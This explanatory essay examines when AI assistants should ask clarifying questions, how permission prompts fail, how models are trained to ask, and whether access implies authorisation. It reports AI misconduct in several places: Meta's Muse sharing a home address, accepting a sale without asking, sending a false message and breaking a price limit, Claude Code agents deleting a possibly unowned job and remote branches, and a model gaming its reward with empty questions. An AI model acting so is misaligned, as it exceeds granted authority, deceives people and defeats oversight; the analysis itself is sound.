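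Programmers who stopped typing were often thinking hard about the program's design, but the assistant treated a long pause as a sign that they had attention to spare. It did better when it waited for a clear end to a step, such as the programmer running the code. People responded to 67% of the messages it sent at those points. It also sent many messages that just acknowledged a finished piece of code and asked whether the programmer needed anything else. People ignored about half of the messages it sent after they finished a piece of code.

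Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers who used an AI assistant built into a JetBrains code editor during five days of normal work. The assistant offered help 229 times, at three kinds of moment. Developers took up 52% of the offers made after they committed changes, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's record. After they rejected an edit by the AI, they took up only 31% of its offers and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

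Timing may not explain all of that difference, because the assistant offered different things. After a commit it offered to review finished work, while after a rejected edit it offered more help from a tool that had just failed. The third kind of offer, guidance on an ambiguous request, is the closest to a clarifying question, and developers took up 46% of these 35 offers. One developer was surprised that "simplify" wasn't clear enough. People may not see a question as useful if they don't realise their request was ambiguous.

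The same question can also disrupt users much more during some tasks than others. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on a program's architecture or security. It also cites a 65-participant study in which 90% favoured an assistant that took account of the state of their work and 47% favoured a more persistent one.

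### A bad question can be worse than none

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for information on set topics. Some saw clarifying questions above the results that the researchers had written to be good, middling or poor. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue in Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

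| Questions during the session | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Share who found the system helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% |
| A poor one, later another poor one | 2.97 | 48% |
| A poor one, later a good one | 3.04 | 56% |
| A good one, later a poor one | 3.28 | 64% |
| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 | 65% |

Sessions with a poor question before a good one scored lower than sessions with two good ones, so a good question seems to only partly make up for an earlier poor one. But the differences in satisfaction are small, and individual ratings varied by more than a point. The comparison with sessions that had no questions is also rough, because the other rows include only sessions with at least two questions, and some sessions appear in more than one row.

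In this table, people who saw two good questions were more likely to find the system helpful than people who saw none, but they were no more satisfied overall. An earlier paper, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while middling and poor ones did harm. The later study also found that showing only good questions worked better than showing a question every time. An assistant that can't tell whether its question is good may therefore do better not to ask, at least in web search, where the user can search again.

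### When the answer is wrong

The calculation of a question's value assumed that the owner's answer would settle the matter. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested how often people answer correctly. Participants read a product description, which then disappeared from the screen, and had to find the product by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to a series of questions. For 53 participants, the program ignored wrong answers and used the correct ones. For the other 48, it used whatever they said.

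Participants gave wrong answers 17% of the time in the first group and 12% in the second, and were unsure another 10% of the time in both. Almost everyone in the first group said the questions were easy. Wrong answers took about as long as right ones, so a program couldn't have used response time to spot them. For a few questions, almost all the answers were wrong, perhaps because the questions themselves were ambiguous. They all followed the pattern "Is [some feature] relevant to the product you are looking for?", and it isn't obvious what makes a feature relevant.

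Wrong answers made the process worse. People answered an average of 21 questions per product when the program used their real answers, compared with 11 when it didn't. The share who stopped because they were tired rose from 14% to 34%, and the share who found the system helpful fell from 84% to 66%.

A small error rate can cancel the value of a question. In the studio example, asking was worth 9 if the owner always answered correctly. Suppose she picks the wrong Sam with probability e, and the assistant does what she says. Asking is then worth

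(1 − e) × 10 − e × 40 − 1 = 9 − 50e

Sending the contract to Sam Lee without asking was worth 7.5, so asking is better only if she answers wrongly less than 3% of the time. She will probably make fewer mistakes than the shoppers, who were answering from memory about a product they hadn't chosen. But if she is in a hurry and clicks a name without reading the question, she could easily be wrong more often than that.

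Answering questions may also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a language model's response, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They also took about a quarter less time to evaluate it. Some of this reduction could be harmless, since someone who has just answered questions may know better what to look for. But the people who had answered questions also spent less time on responses that contained errors. The owner who has told the assistant "Sam Lee" may be less likely to notice that it attached last year's contract.

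### Choices, open questions and batches

Microsoft's search engine Bing sometimes shows a question above its results, with two to five answers to click. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) covers 74.6 million showings of these questions. General questions that would fit almost any search, such as "What would you like to know about...?", drew relatively few clicks. More specific ones, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew far more, and click rates varied by up to 500% between types of question. The number of answers made little difference, though questions with two answers did slightly worse than those with three, four or five, possibly because two didn't always cover what people wanted.

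People also clicked an answer less than half as often when a search term had several unrelated meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the top results usually covered the most common meaning already, so people went straight to them and didn't need the question. That is another reason to attach a draft to the question, since the owner can ignore the question if the draft is already right.

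These clicks don't show whether choices work better than open text, because every question in Bing came with choices. But choices have a practical advantage over a guess, which people often reject without correcting, as in the tests by Tang and colleagues. An owner who clicks "Sam Novak" supplies the missing fact. The list should still let her type another answer, in case she means a third Sam who isn't in her address book.

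The evidence on asking several questions at once is indirect. Mark and colleagues found that even relevant interruptions cause stress, so one interruption with three questions should be easier on the owner than three interruptions. The shoppers in the product study answered 11 questions in a row at about seven seconds each, and few stopped from fatigue while the program was making progress, but they had set aside time to answer questions. Questions that come up only during the work can wait until the end of a step if the assistant has other work that doesn't depend on the answers.

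Users may be less comfortable approving large changes all at once. When Kuo and colleagues interviewed seven developers about an early version of their assistant, the developers preferred several small changes to a single large one. One said it felt too risky to accept everything at once. Checking three long changes to a program behind a single "Accept" button is harder than answering three short questions together.

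### Approving almost everything

People find it harder to stay attentive to permission prompts than to clarifying questions, because the right answer to a permission prompt is nearly always yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

That figure alone doesn't show that they weren't reading, because a careful user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe and useful. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

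The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. With none of their own work at risk, they might have approved commands that would alarm the owner of the files. But people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being watched. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to represent adequate protection.

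Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. Almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. 62% of users had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Automated checks, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, have since replaced many of the prompts by default.

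### Whole plans and single steps

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The two percentages don't prove this, though it may be true, because a plan gives the user many more things to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each. If the objections are independent, the chance that she objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. So the whole difference could arise even if she paid equal attention to each plan step and each permission prompt. People may also reject a plan because they want a different result, whereas a permission prompt is mostly about whether a command is safe.

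A plan has other advantages that don't depend on these figures. The user reads it once instead of responding to 16 prompts, and she sees it before the agent has done any work she might have to throw away. She can also catch mistakes that don't show in any single step. If the agent planned to tidy her desktop by deleting every file, no single command would look odd to someone who had approved the one before it, but the whole plan would look wrong. She still can't use the plan to check steps the agent adds later, so the agent will still need to ask some questions as it works.

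### Stopping to ask and being interrupted

A user can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across about 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

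Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have answered questions that Claude Code should have asked. A Claude model categorized all of these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

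A sensible agent would ask more often on hard tasks, but doing so doesn't show that its questions were good. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted a larger share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), about 9% compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, users can step in only while they are watching, and an always-on agent does much of its work unwatched.

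### Do more questions protect the user?

The case for frequent questions is that even an inattentive person stops some mistakes. In a real project, the 143 testers who refused the dangerous command would have prevented damage, and a company that removes its prompts without replacing them loses that protection. Regular questions also keep people involved in the work. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, some programmers felt they understood their own code less well when the AI took the initiative, and worried about maintaining it later.

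The case against asking is that users learn from each needless prompt that they can safely click "Allow" without reading. Users who get tired of the prompts may also turn them off and miss the important ones. OpenAI's rules for its models likewise warn against excessive confirmations.

For a rough comparison based on the Claude Code experiment, suppose that people stop 17% of the dangerous actions they are asked about when prompts are rare and 5% when prompts are frequent, and that fatigue causes the difference. An agent that asks rarely then does better if its prompts cover more than about 29% of the dangerous actions, since 0.29 × 17% is about 5%. A fairly crude method of choosing what to ask about would be enough. This supports asking less often, but permission prompts are a weak safeguard either way, because at least 83% of the dangerous actions still get through.

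Clarifying questions should be less prone to this kind of fatigue. Someone who has clicked "Allow" 50 times can click it again without thinking, but a question like "Sam Lee or Sam Novak?" has no answer that is always right. People can still choose carelessly. Zamani and colleagues found that an answer's position on the screen affected how often people clicked it. If the assistant always lists its best guess first, a hurried owner may confirm that guess even when it's wrong.

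## Can models be trained to know when to ask?

Models often detect that a request is ambiguous but answer it anyway, and ordinary preference training is a likely cause. In this training, raters read a conversation and rank several possible replies. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more replies like the highest-ranked ones.

Raters rank a model's replies without seeing the next turn, which is when a clarifying question would help. Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?" One reply names the star of the 1982 film, and another asks which version the user means. A rater who has the 1982 film in mind gets a complete answer from the first reply and nothing yet from the second. A rater who hasn't thought about versions will probably also choose the reply that looks finished. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024)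 speculate that such rankings are why models assume one reading of a request.

### Judging a question by what follows it

One remedy is to have raters rank the replies only after they have answered the clarifying question and seen the model's next reply. If three raters each have a different version of Annie in mind, naming the star of the 1982 film satisfies one of them, while asking which version they mean can satisfy all three. When a question and a direct answer satisfy the same number of raters, the direct answer is ranked higher, which discourages needless questions.

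Zhang and colleagues simulated the raters. They took Google search queries to which people had given several different answers, and treated each answer as coming from a different user. They then trained three fairly small models. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well Llama 3's answers matched the ones users expected.

| Version of Llama 3 | Share of queries where it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
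| Always answers directly | 0% | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions only | 100% | 31.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on rankings of single replies | 100% | 30.9 |
| Always asks, then trained on rankings made one exchange later | 100% | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the later rankings | 57% | 29.1 |

The later rankings led to better questions. Rankings of single replies did not improve Llama 3 and improved the other two models by only 2.4 and 0.7 points.

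The models learned less about when to ask. Llama 2's choices matched people's judgments of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did somewhat better at recognising clear queries that it could answer correctly by itself (61.9% against 55.4%).

Asking also raised Llama 3's score on clear queries, from 31.2 to 42.9, which is suspicious because a clear query has nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. A real user who asks who played Annie doesn't know the answer, so they couldn't give such a hint.

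### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user continues the conversation for a turn or more. The reward for the reply is the average, over these continuations, of

task success + engagement − length penalty

Another language model rates the engagement, and the penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write.

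In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote one that made everything lowercase and removed common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. The trained model asked about such choices first. A reward for immediate task success would give that question zero because it contains no code, while a reward that looks ahead gives it credit for the correct program that follows.

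Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document editing, programming and mathematics. They report an average improvement of 18.5% over the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask. This is a relative improvement on low scores. The share of correct programs rose from 11% to 13%, and that of correct mathematics answers from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with a plain, a prompted or a trained model. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the plain one, and took 10.4% less time. Those who used the prompted model took about 6% longer than those who used the plain one, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Someone using the trained model also had to repeat information they had already given it.

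### Rewarding what a question recovers

A reward for the whole conversation doesn't show which question helped. CIGAsk, the training method Li and colleagues published in September 2026, adds one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking something useful.

The main test uses questions about company accounts, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The model is given a table with figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user replied that they were asking about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave a wrong figure that combined the years. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right answer, 73,260.

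The reward for timing depends on whether people had labelled the query ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The asymmetry is in the last cell. A model that correctly doesn't ask gets nothing for it, so it can't collect a bonus on every clear query by never asking. This also makes the model readier to ask when it is unsure. If p is the probability that the query is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p. Asking is better whenever p is above one third. With +0.3 in the last cell, the threshold would be one half. (This leaves out the separate reward for the final answer.)

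To judge the content of the question, Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model, one that stays fixed while the other learns. The copy estimates how probable the right answer is with the user's reply and without it. The reward is

0.3 × (log probability with the reply − log probability without it)

In a made-up example, the answer "December 31, 2019" raises the probability of 73,260 from 0.2 to 0.8. The difference in natural logs is about 1.39, so the question that drew out the date scores 0.42. "Could you provide more context?" draws out nothing new, so the probability stays at 0.2 and the question scores 0.

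The copy has to be frozen because a model that scores its own questions changes the scoring as it learns. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions, it asked about 23% of the ambiguous queries, compared with 87% when the frozen copy scored them.

The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the financial questions. The score measures how closely the final answer matches the right one, with a maximum of 1.

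| Version | Score | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained to imitate examples | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the answer only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Also rewarded for content | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Also rewarded for timing | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
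| Rewarded for all three | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Much of the improvement over prompting came from better answers to financial questions, since the model rewarded only for its answers hardly ever asked the user anything. The two extra rewards added another 0.11. The timing reward made the model ask, and the content reward made its questions more useful.

The model asked on 26% of clear queries, and only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, it would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be needless. The same training worked much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones. By the same calculation, about one in six of its questions would be needless.

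### Scoring questions by what they reveal about the goal

A financial question has one right answer, but an agent that uses tools may have to learn several things about what the user wants. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor another agent and, after each tool call, either ask the user a question or stay silent.

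In training, the researchers have a written description of the user's true goal. The model estimates how probable that description is before and after the user's reply. The reward is the change in the description's average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), or zero if the model stays silent.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black size 6 sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and settle the difference with a gift card the agent doesn't know about. Asking her to confirm the grey sneakers moves the average from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay gets the gift card number and moves the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This means each piece of the true goal has become about 1.9 times as probable on average.

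Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the main agent's success rate. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without questions. Even when the user stated every detail at the start, the agent succeeded only 18% of the time, so vague requests explain few of its failures. Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to about 27%.

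### When an informative answer changes nothing

Rewarding a question for how much it reveals can still teach a model to ask for facts that don't affect the task, such as the user's favourite airline when the only two flights are on the same one. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward a question for how much it improves the agent's success, which is closer to the value of information. They run the agent from the same point in a conversation several times after making it ask a particular question, and several times leaving it free to choose what to do. The question's value is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. The agent may still ask questions of its own in the second set, so a question gets no credit if the agent would have done just as well without being made to ask it.

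These values change during training. An agent that learns to look up a fact no longer needs to ask for it, while one that gets better at using answers may gain more from the same question. CLEAT keeps measuring the values and uses them to train both the agent and a second program that decides when to ask. With Qwen3-4B, it had the highest average score in all ten test settings, beating the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a set of travel tasks. It needs a simulated user, because a real one can't go through the same moment several times.

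Separating the decision to ask from the wording of the question has another advantage. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a shopping game in which a model must work out which item a customer means. A right choice scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one scores 0.9. A model that only imitates good examples never learns these values. It treats a needless question and a wrong jacket as equal mistakes, and it won't ask less if the penalty for asking rises.

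Khebour and Krishnaswamy left the question-writing model unchanged and trained a small program to choose between the model's best question and its best answer. The program chose the right number of questions more consistently than two standard methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The studio owner's assistant could in principle learn to ask fewer questions during her meetings without changing how it words them.

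### Training compared with prompting

Telling a model to ask would take much less work than training it. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated customers booking hotels, trains and restaurants. The study replaced up to 40% of the customers' sentences with a marker for inaudible speech, to imitate people who leave things out. A prompt warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap. With the prompt, success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 for a trained one, whereas reinforcement learning added 16.8 points.

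That comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the trained agent had also practised making bookings. A second experiment shows more directly why extra questions achieved so little. Bao and colleagues took 150 conversations in which the agent seemed to have missed something important, and restarted each from that point. Restoring the lost words raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat them produced 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking every time anything was inaudible produced only 12%.

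Training on incomplete replies alone didn't help either. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every turn in a successful conversation the same credit, including turns that repeat a failed search. Bao and colleagues had the agent note before each action what the task required, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. They then compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation, and gave more credit to those that led to better results. This raised success with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8% for one small model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for another. Writing the notes without comparing turns didn't improve results.

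All the models trained in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models may respond better to an instruction, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when researchers told it that the user was busy. A developer using a larger model should probably try a good prompt before training it.

### Asking to collect the reward

A model rewarded for asking questions may learn to ask ones that earn rewards without helping anyone. In early runs by Deng and colleagues, the model kept asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated user was so cooperative that it answered by revealing the next part of its goal. The model collected high rewards without working out what was missing.

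The researchers fixed this with a stricter simulated user, which answered questions like "Anything else?" with "No, that's all." But a busy owner might well reply, "Yes, the lawyer has to see it first." A simulated user that never gives such an answer teaches the model to avoid a question that sometimes works, especially for finding rules that nothing else suggests.

A simulated user can also be too unreliable to learn from. When Li and colleagues used a much smaller model as their simulated user, it answered correctly in only one of the eight cases they checked. In one case, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user meant the change between two quarters. The assistant model trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous queries, down from 87%. Real people sometimes answer wrongly too, so a model that learns only from perfect replies will probably overestimate how useful asking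 is.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters to people. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model trained on real users' messages to chatbots. The first assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, that assistant beat the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The second assistant beat the untrained one 58% of the time and the first one 57% of the time.

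Using a larger model to play the user didn't help, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. People judged general help with writing, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of clarifying questions. Its results also seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose simulated user was also a language model playing a part, but whose assistant real people preferred. The studies' different starting models or rewards could explain the difference. Until real people have tried an assistant, a high score with a simulated user is weak evidence that it will work well for them.

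### From one task to another

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to ask clarifying questions about programming would also ask sensibly about short passages of text. After training, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. They describe this as successful generalisation. The model got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but if 22% of the questions are ambiguous, as in Li and colleagues' version of the data, about two thirds of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

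Li and colleagues say that their method transfers across datasets, but they retrained the model for each one, using new labels for which queries were ambiguous. They also gave the model trained on company accounts 500 ordinary search queries without retraining it, and it asked for clarification on 9.4% of them. They take this as a sign of restraint, but the model probably asked too seldom. The queries came from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used, and people who examined that collection found about 56% of its queries ambiguous.

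Deng and colleagues' model did better. Although it learned only from shop customers, it raised the average success rate of five agents on airline tasks from 24.5% to 29.9%, a bigger gain than on the shop tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gain amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent. Shop and airline requests can also lack similar details, such as an order number or payment method. An assistant trained on both would still have had no practice with a design studio whose lawyer checks the larger contracts.

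## Does access to context give an assistant permission to act?

A better-trained assistant might always know which Sam the owner meant, but it would still need to know whether she has agreed to let it send contracts without showing them to her. Evidence about what a user wants is often useless for determining what she has authorised, and vice versa.

Suppose an always-on assistant reads an email in which a client asks for the paperwork, and finds a finished contract with the client's name on it. Its owner hasn't told it to do anything. The assistant is 99% sure that she wants the client to have the contract, and 60% sure that she lets it send contracts on its own. If the two are independent, the chance that sending the contract is both wanted and authorised is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. Even if the assistant read her notes and old messages and became certain of what she wants, the chance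 would rise only to 60%. To raise it further, the assistant needs her agreement, given now or earlier.

A typed request gives an assistant permission to take the steps plainly needed to carry it out. For example, "Send Sam the contract" authorises the assistant to send it, since nobody could follow the request any other way. Problems arise when the assistant adds steps, such as accepting a change to the payment terms because the client asked for one.

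Access to an account is even weaker evidence of permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The studio's assistant needs a general ability to send email in order to send even one message, so its access is always wider than the permission for that message.

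The two uncertainties call for different responses:

| | She has authorised the action | She hasn't, or it isn't clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Her wish is clear** | Act | Ask for approval |
| **Her wish is unclear** | Ask what she wants, or act on a stated assumption | Show her a plan that covers both |

An assistant that confuses access to context with permission to act can ask a question and still be wrong. For example, asking whether to send a contract to Sam Lee or Sam Novak doesn't help if the owner wanted to read it once more before anyone received it.

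### A keyboard, an address and "always allow"

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and put Meta's agent Muse in charge of the sale. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes this as an experiment by Robb, who regularly reviews consumer technology and wanted to see whether Muse could do the bargaining for him.

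Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave the buyer his home address when asked, and agreed to a pickup. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes the times of that evening's events from a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and messaged several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account said "Yep I'm here!", though Robb wasn't available. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized from Robb's account, offered to try again another day, and late that night told Robb what had happened.

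David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote publicly that in similar reports Meta had looked into, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

According to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, the Associated Press report on the case, Robb later learned from Meta that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile. He had also entered his pickup address there, as part of a template for Muse's replies to buyers. So Muse had asked for permission once, before there was a buyer, a price or a time. Robb had thought it would check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer, regardless of the setting.

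Muse also seems to have suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the pricing error and didn't comment further.

### Bad inference, broad permission or poor explanation?

Muse's reading of what Robb wanted was mostly sensible. He wanted to sell a keyboard, a buyer has to know where to collect it, and he had written down the address for that purpose. Anyone with only those facts would have been fairly sure that Robb wanted some buyer to have his address eventually. The weak point was the timing, because Muse agreed to a pickup that evening without checking that Robb would be there to hand over the keyboard. Asking "Can you meet a buyer at 9:15 tonight?" would have settled that, and it would also have let Robb know that a stranger was coming to his home.

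The permission was broad. An "always allow" setting covers every message to a buyer, although giving out a home address has very different consequences from confirming that a keyboard is still for sale. Robb could apparently have chosen a narrower permission. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, people can let Muse read from a service but not write to it, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

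A narrower permission needn't have meant many more interruptions. Suppose someone sells ten items and each attracts eight messages. If the seller had to approve every reply, they would get 80 prompts, and few people would still be reading them by the end. If Muse could answer ordinary questions without asking but had to stop before closing a deal, the seller would get ten prompts, and each could show the price, time and address.

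Meta can reply that Robb did more than most users to authorise what happened, because he chose the setting and filled in the template. If Muse had asked him anyway, "always allow" wouldn't have meant much. But Meta had given people reason to expect a check. Axios reported at Muse's launch that it is designed to require approval for more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Someone who knew that could reasonably assume that his home address counted as sensitive and that the setting covered only the rest. If "always allow" also switches off that check, users should learn this when they click it.

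A broad permission that Robb misunderstood therefore explains the address and the accepted offer better than a bad inference does. How much of the misunderstanding was Meta's fault depends on the wording of the permission, which the press reports don't quote. Robb is one user, and he approached it "like a guinea pig", so he may have clicked through the setup faster than someone with more at stake. But he tries out new technology for a living, so if he didn't realise what he had agreed to, plenty of less experienced users won't either.

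The other two failures don't fit this explanation. "Yep I'm here!" was false, and permission to answer buyers doesn't include permission to tell them false things. Muse also didn't follow Robb's instruction about his minimum price. Robb had already stated the minimum, so neither inference nor permission was at issue, and more clarifying questions wouldn't have prevented the failure.

### "Cancel my job" and "clean up old branches"

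The same two uncertainties arise in much more routine work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes two short cases adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its programming agent.

In the first, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a long computation running on a cluster, a group of shared computers. The agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Anthropic notes that this may not have been the job the user meant, and that it could have belonged to someone else.

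Not knowing which job the user meant and not having permission to stop it are separate problems. If she had two jobs running, the agent couldn't be sure which one she wanted to stop, but asking her would have settled it. If the closest match belonged to a colleague, a clearer request wouldn't have helped, because she can't give an agent permission to do something she has no right to do herself. The word "my" also limited her request to her own jobs. Clusters normally record who started each job, so the agent could have checked that first. If it found one job under her name, it could have stopped that job, and if it found none, it should have told her.

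In the second case, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Programmers keep local copies on their own machines and remote copies on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local ones.

An agent could correctly identify every old branch and still go too far. The user is entitled to tidy her own machine, but the remote copies may matter to people outside the conversation. This ambiguity is easier to handle than the two Sams because one reading contains the other. The agent can tidy the local branches, list the old remote ones and ask whether those should go too. At worst, the user wanted both and has to send one more message. The agent has no such partial step with the two Sams, because sending the contract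 to either one is wrong if the owner meant the other.

Starting with the narrower reading of a request works only if the agent reports what it left undone. Otherwise the user will think the server is tidy too.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with both uncertainties, in different passages. It starts by ranking instructions by authority. Guidelines rank lowest, and context such as a user's history can implicitly override them. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages can't override root rules, which rank highest.

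OpenAI's root rules include a requirement that the assistant keep to what the user has agreed to. Context may therefore change how the assistant writes, but it can't by itself extend what the assistant may do. Text the assistant retrieves with its tools also has no authority by default. Tuesday's email is evidence of what the studio owner wants, but her assistant doesn't have to treat Sam Lee's request for the paperwork as an instruction.

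When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. The assistant should assume that people want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and it shouldn't bother them with trivial questions. When it acts through tools and the user's goals are unclear, it should be more cautious and minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This caution has much the same effect as a large penalty for mistakes in the expected-utility rule.

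Understanding what a user wants does not always entitle an assistant to act on it. In OpenAI's example, a user is having a difficult time with a peer. The assistant can suggest what the user might say, but it must never message the peer on its own to sort things out, even if it is right that the user wants a reconciliation.

The second uncertainty concerns what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy, meaning the actions, costs and side effects that a user has agreed the assistant may decide on alone. The scope should also specify when the assistant has to stop and ask. The user and the assistant can negotiate it at the start of a task, much as a consulting firm submits a description of the work it will do, or the product's design can set it. In one example, a programmer has switched on an option that applies code changes automatically, so the assistant fixes a memory leak in the programmer's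 editor and then explains the fix.

"Always allow" was also a scope set by a product's design, but OpenAI's definition requires both sides to understand the scope, and Robb didn't. The programmer could also see the changes in the editor and undo them, whereas Robb couldn't see his agent's messages to a buyer unless he went looking for them.

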